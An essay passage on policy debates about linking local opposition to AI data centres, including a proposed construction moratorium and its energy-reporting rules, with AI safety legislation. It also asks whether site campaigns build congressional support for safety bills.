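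Supporters of growth object to the halt itself. They point to construction work, tax revenue, and the medical and scientific progress that more computing might bring, and they warn that China would catch up. The length of the delay would depend on a Congress that has so far struggled to bring AI bills to a vote, so companies could not plan around it. Safety research also needs computing power. A safety law that voters associated with lost jobs would have more opponents than one that had never halted construction.

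Those who favour linking the causes reply that buildings are the part of AI that a government can see, because satellites can spot a new site and utilities can measure its power use, while a model is only a file. The moratorium bill would require public reports every three months on the energy use of every AI data centre. Its sponsors want the reports partly to help people who live nearby, but a safety regulator could also use them to estimate which companies have enough computing power to train the largest models. Regulators would need this kind of information to apply the SAFE AI Act's limits on the resources used in AI development.

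On growth, supporters of a halt argue that most of the promised jobs last only as long as construction, and that a temporary halt only delays investment. This is fair for a halt of a few months but weaker for one of several years, since companies would by then have built elsewhere.

A better argument for the link is that site campaigns recruit people whom safety organisations do not reach. A retired farmer who has read a developer's permit application and questioned a council knows how to put pressure on an official, and may be willing to do it again on another issue. So far there is little evidence that many campaigners have gone on to do so. Researchers could look for evidence of the link among legislators. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, represents Loudoun County, at the heart of northern Virginia's data centre cluster. One sponsor proves nothing, but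 if members of Congress from districts with contested sites supported safety bills more often than members of the same party from similar districts without them, the site campaigns would probably be helping to build support for safety law.
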